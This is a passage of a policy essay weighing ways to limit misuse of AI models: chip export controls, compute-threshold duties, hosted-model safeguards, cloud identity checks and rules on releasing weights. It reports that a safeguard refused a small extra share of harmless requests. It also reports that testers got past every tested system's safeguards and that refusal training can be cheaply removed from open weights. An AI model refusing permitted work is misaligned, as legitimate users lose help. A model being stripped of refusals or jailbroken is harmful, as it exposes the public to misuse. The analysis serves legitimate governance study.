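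A control delays access for less time than intended if officials hesitate to enforce it. In this case, the company was still not on the government's trade blacklist two years after Commerce began to investigate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had acted too late, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to protect relations with China.

Chinese companies have also gained computing power by renting remote access to chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At those shares, renting would add a third to China's domestic capacity in 2026 and half in 2027. The November 2026 rule is meant to reduce these shares, but it is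 too new to know whether it will.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies have behaved as if chips were scarce. They train models in Thailand and Malaysia, which they would have much less reason to do if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Singh reports that DeepSeek now plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software. Changing suppliers takes engineering time that American competitors can spend on their models.

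But a few months is a small gap after four years of controls. DeepSeek has also shown that a developer can do a lot with limited computation. Its V3.2-Exp model easily outperforms GPT-4, though it was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, as an example of progress without more computation.

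Some of the apparent success may be due to leaked chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. If he is right, enforcement has failed badly, and these models are not evidence that Chinese companies can do without the best chips.

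The formula for the decline gives an idea of what to expect. If the controls left a Chinese developer with a quarter of the computation it would otherwise have had, and the requirement fell tenfold a year, the developer would arrive

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 10} \approx 0.6\ \text{years}$$

late, or about seven months. At a threefold yearly fall, the delay would be 15 months. The observed lag is roughly what a partly effective control would produce. It is also what one might see without any controls, if American companies simply had more money and an earlier start. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but no one can say how many of the four to eight months are due to them.

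### What defenders would have to finish

Even a short delay is useful if defenders are working. Suppose a defence takes *T* months from the moment somebody notices a dangerous capability in a closed model. Open-weight models would reach the same capability after *L* months, and a restriction adds *D* months to that. The public is then exposed, with the capability available and the defence unfinished, for

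$$E = \max(0,\ T - L - D)$$

months. If the defence takes 18 months and open models are five months behind, the exposure lasts 13 months. A restriction that adds six months cuts it to seven. Delay beyond the point where the defence is ready does nothing more against that attack. And if defenders use the extra time to put off their own work, *T* grows along with *D* and the restriction achieves nothing.

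Governments have been slow with DNA screening. The White House policy will reach full force 29 months after President Trump ordered it. Open models are five months behind, so a restriction would have to add 24 months to cover a defence that takes this long. If the computation a capability requires falls tenfold a year, the restriction would have to leave developers of open models with a hundredth of the computation they would otherwise have. If it falls threefold a year, it would have to leave them with a ninth. Either restriction would be drastic, and would cover only the time needed for a policy that leaves out privately funded buyers.

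Starting on defences earlier would be much cheaper. A government can make DNA suppliers screen their orders before it sees a dangerous model. If a defence is already in place when the capability appears, there is no need to delay the capability.

Software makers can work faster. A browser company that sends out updates every few weeks could use the early access to closed models discussed earlier to find and fix many flaws within the current lag, though some users would install the fixes late or never. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

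A better model may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They therefore recommend DNA screening and controls on laboratory equipment for when many people have the dangerous knowledge. They also want governments to oversee large computing clusters.

This assumes that somebody notices the capability at once. Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after the public has started to use it. By then, open-weight developers may have spent months catching up, leaving defenders that much less time to prepare.

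## Could narrower measures on models and cloud services do the same work?

A GPU restriction fails the third question of the proportionality test if a milder measure would prevent as much misuse. DNA screening may be that measure for biology, but it can't prevent hacking or fraud. Other measures apply to the model or the service that runs it rather than to chip sales. Governments can impose duties on developers of very large models, expect companies that host models to refuse dangerous requests, make cloud companies identify their customers, or restrict the publication of weights.

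### Duties that start at a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

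The threshold is somewhat flexible. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate other models as posing a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, and it can change the threshold.

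In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold, but in September 2025 he signed a lighter one, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. The state laws may not last, because President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

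These laws burden very few people. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that 10²⁵ operations cost about 7 million dollars, using what they call an optimistic rental price. The European Commission put the cost in the tens of millions. The duties can address any misuse that a developer tests for, including hacking.

But officials mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers ask the EU to develop ways to verify developers' claims about computation and test results. It also relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. Without a law like the AI Act, the companies would be free to ignore such questions.

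### Is training computation a good first filter?

A regulator has to decide which new models deserve attention before anyone knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler argue that the amount of computation used in training is currently the best measure for this. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model. Developers also can't easily evade the measure, because using less computation with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

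They admit that it is a crude measure of risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is loose. In an invented case where each link has a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connects computation with risk, the overall correlation is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

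and computation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to trigger tests and reports, and the test results to determine which precautions a developer must take.

Sara Hooker is more critical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI company that the rules might affect (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*).

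One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. It has only 4% as many parameters, but the laws count operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Llama 3 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from 3.5 trillion, so the ratio of their training computation is

$$\frac{6 \times 8 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12}}{6 \times 180 \times 10^{9} \times 3.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.19$$

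Llama therefore did better with about a fifth of the computation. That is a smaller difference, but it still supports her point. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, discussed earlier, is a stronger example because it is below the EU's threshold, while the weaker GPT-4 is above it.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of thresholds in existing law, which is to select models for testing. This is a fair reply to her claim that thresholds misjudge risk, since a filter can select some harmless models and still be useful. But it doesn't address the dangerous models that the filter misses, which the law may never require anyone to test.

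Legislators can't fix this simply by lowering the compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Even those numbers may be more than regulators can handle. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

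Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the threshold would rise as the most advanced models improved, whereas misuse depends on what Toner calls a fixed capability. Later models with a dangerous capability would therefore fall below the threshold and escape scrutiny just as more people became able to train them.

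#### Models that compute more to answer a question

Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A user can often get a better answer by letting the model compute for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb in which multiplying the computation per answer by ten is worth as much as multiplying the training computation by 10^0.7, or about five. If a user gives a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP 10,000 times the usual computation, it might perform like one trained with

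$$10^{24 + 0.7 \times 4} = 10^{26.8}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is above both the European and Californian thresholds, although the model itself is below them. Ord warns that many methods stop improving long before a 10,000-fold increase, so this example is closer to a worst case.

A law could also count the computation used for each answer, but it would then regulate how people use a model as well as which models exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference.

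Reasoning models have also weakened the case for Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only the computation used in pre-training. They proposed this because later training usually added about 1% to the total, but developers of reasoning models now use much more computation in later training. One such phase is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. xAI says Grok 4 used about as much computation in this phase as in pre-training. The EU and California count both pre-training and later training, which is the wiser approach.

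Ord sees one benefit for preventing misuse if a dangerous ability appears only after a great deal of computation per answer, because anyone who downloads the model has to supply that computation. Suppose an ordinary answer has 500 tokens and the dangerous one needs 10,000 times as many. The two gaming cards described earlier, which generate 29 tokens a second, would take about two days to produce it. That delay would hinder someone who wanted to attack thousands of companies, but not someone with a single target who was willing to wait.

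Thresholds still have some use because the largest training runs have kept growing and the leading companies' best models are still far above the cutoff. Thresholds now work better for finding the most important developers than for finding every dangerous model.

### Safeguards on hosted models

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can see each request and decide whether to answer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some use a second model to check the conversation. They also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users. For biology and hacking, the leading American companies have added verified access, which requires users who want the most sensitive help to show who they are and why they need it. Anthropic went further with its Mythos model, strictly limiting its release after finding how good it was at discovering software flaws, according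 to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

Safeguards on AI models have had mixed results but are improving. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that using other models as checks on Claude cut the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. The tested version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and used about 24% more computation. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to get help with biological misuse had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to get past would probably stop most novices, though a novice may find a method that an expert has published.

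Honest specialists bear most of the burden of verified access. A virologist or a security engineer may have to prove their identity, wait for approval or accept a weaker model. Verified access is still a much smaller restriction than a limit on chips, because it affects only people who ask for particular kinds of help. It works much like a DNA supplier's customer screening.

However, a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Verified access might have helped Anthropic expose a fake security firm earlier than it did in 2025. But it would do little against fraud, because no company could ask everyone who wants help with a persuasive email to prove good intentions.

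Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found that major companies already have the technology for 15 of them. The measures work against users of low or medium skill if the company hosting the model cooperates. None is adequate against a government that hosts the model itself and wants to evade the rules.

These safeguards intrude more on privacy than a limit on chips does. A register of GPUs records who owns them, while a company that monitors accounts may read what people ask about their health, work or politics. Using software to check conversations and keeping flagged ones only briefly would reduce the harm to privacy but not remove it. Someone who cares more about privacy than about owning hardware could reasonably consider monitoring the harsher measure.

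Companies may also be tempted to check less than they should, because a refusal can send a paying customer to a competitor, just as a DNA supplier can lose orders by screening. The American government's programme for testing new models is voluntary, so in the US a company that checks too little mainly risks its reputation. The EU's requirement that companies reduce systemic risks is a better answer, provided that the Commission enforces it.

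### Customer checks by cloud companies

Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented chips avoids the safeguards of a hosted one, but the cloud company could still find out who they are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed identity checks in 2023 for customers who develop advanced AI. According to Ansari's summary, Heim and other colleagues later argued that cloud companies could also keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules.

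The US Commerce Department proposed broad identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, whatever the size of the account. They would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. Public comments closed at the end of April 2024, and the department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. Trump has since revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. But the identity checks go back to an order Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, in January 2021, so his administration could revive them without reversing its own position.

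Checks on large customers cost little and affect few people, but they would miss most misuse. At the price used earlier, 5.60 dollars an hour for an H100, the arithmetic for a million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model costs

$$\frac{8}{60} \times 5.60 \approx 0.75\ \text{dollars}$$

No threshold meant for training runs would catch a customer who spends 75 cents. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer only if they were foreign, along with every foreign student and small business. An American planning the same crime could have rented the chips without any check.

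Even checking every customer's identity would not show whether a customer wants to find flaws in their own network or in a hospital's. Checks would be more useful after an attack, when investigators could trace the rented machines to a person, and the prospect of being traced might deter some people beforehand. Professional criminals would use stolen identities, as they do with bank accounts, or rent from a foreign company with looser rules. The November 2026 export rule requires some foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers, but it is meant to identify Chinese companies rather than criminals.

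### Rules on publishing model weights

A government could require developers to test a model before they publish its weights, and forbid publication if the model is too dangerous. The rule would burden only the developer and the people who would have used the model. It is the only one of these measures that could keep a dangerous model from people with their own GPUs, and it would work against hacking as well as biological misuse.

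Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if they apply at the right points. A rule on releases must apply before publication. Training a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests would not make it safe to publish, because users can cheaply train the refusals away, as researchers did with Llama 2.

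Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI reported in 2025 that they had filtered texts about biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model's other abilities did not suffer, and it resisted 300 million tokens of further training on biological threats. A release rule could therefore require developers to filter the training data instead of withholding the model. Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

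Officials would have to judge how much danger a model adds to what is already public. Blocking a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one, and any country acting alone would soon face that situation. An American rule could stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing a model but not Moonshot in Beijing. European law applies to large open-weight models from any country if the developer offers them in the EU, but fining the developer doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

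#### What US officials have discussed

American officials have considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but mostly not to prevent misuse by individuals. The debate grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* relays a report that officials had looked at sanctions, security warnings and liability for American companies that host the models. Officials also discussed barring cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers but backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August, the White House told American companies that it would not include Chinese open-weight models in its voluntary tests.

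Reports from November 2026 mention a ban on downloading the models. Singh traces this idea to an unnamed source at a Chinese AI laboratory, who said that American lawmakers could consider it, so it is a developer's fear and not a known government plan. Three days later, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described a much milder idea, under which companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the plan had much support, and noted that officials had stopped short of restricting the models.

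The officials say they are worried about theft of American technology and dependence on China. A download ban would address those worries better than it would prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore a ban that companies such as Airbnb would obey. It also would not stop downloads outside the United States.

#### The case for openness

Open-weight models are cheap, and a company can run them on its own machines without showing its data to anyone. AsiaOne reported that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Small companies and researchers would lose most from a ban, since they can least afford the closed alternatives.

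Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, says they can outperform commercial models at cyber defence. That is plausible partly because a hosted model may refuse a defender's request that looks like an attacker's. Nvidia started an alliance for open security tools that soon had more than 230 members.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most companies behind an open letter against regulating open-weight models have a business interest in those models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, face cheaper Chinese competitors. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

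A strict rule could also push users to worse providers. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, warned that if the large cloud companies became too nervous to offer Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". Carlson's objection to DNA controls is similar, but it is stronger here because anyone can copy a model perfectly at almost no cost.

The case for openness is good for most models, because they add little to what an attacker can already get, but it is much weaker for a model that would be the first to let a novice take over a hospital's network. A rule that delayed publication only for such models, while software makers fixed the flaws those models could find, would preserve most of the benefits of openness. The rule would work only if the United States and China both applied it.

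### When a comparable model is public

All these measures depend, to different degrees, on the strongest models staying with developers whom a government can identify.

| Measure | While the strongest models are closed | Once a comparable model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Duties above a compute threshold | Developers test the models that attackers would want most | The duties apply to new models but not to people who use copies |
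| Safeguards on hosted models | The company can refuse, monitor and ban | A misuser can switch to the public model and remove its refusals |
| Cloud customer checks | They help investigators trace people who rent chips | They still do, but a misuser can run the model on their own hardware |
| Release rules | They can keep a dangerous model from becoming public | They come too late for that model |

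Safeguards on hosted models lose the most. Let *q* be the share of misusers who need a hosted model because nothing they can download is good enough, and *h* the share of those whom the safeguards stop. The safeguards then prevent a share

$$R = q \times h$$

of the misuse. If *q* is 80% and *h* is 90%, they prevent 72%. If a developer publishes a comparable model and *q* falls to 20%, they prevent only 18%, and even perfect safeguards would prevent no more than 20%. Open-weight models have recently followed the best closed ones within months, so *q* can fall quickly after each new capability appears. A DNA supplier's refusal doesn't depend on *q*, because the customer still needs the DNA whichever model they used.
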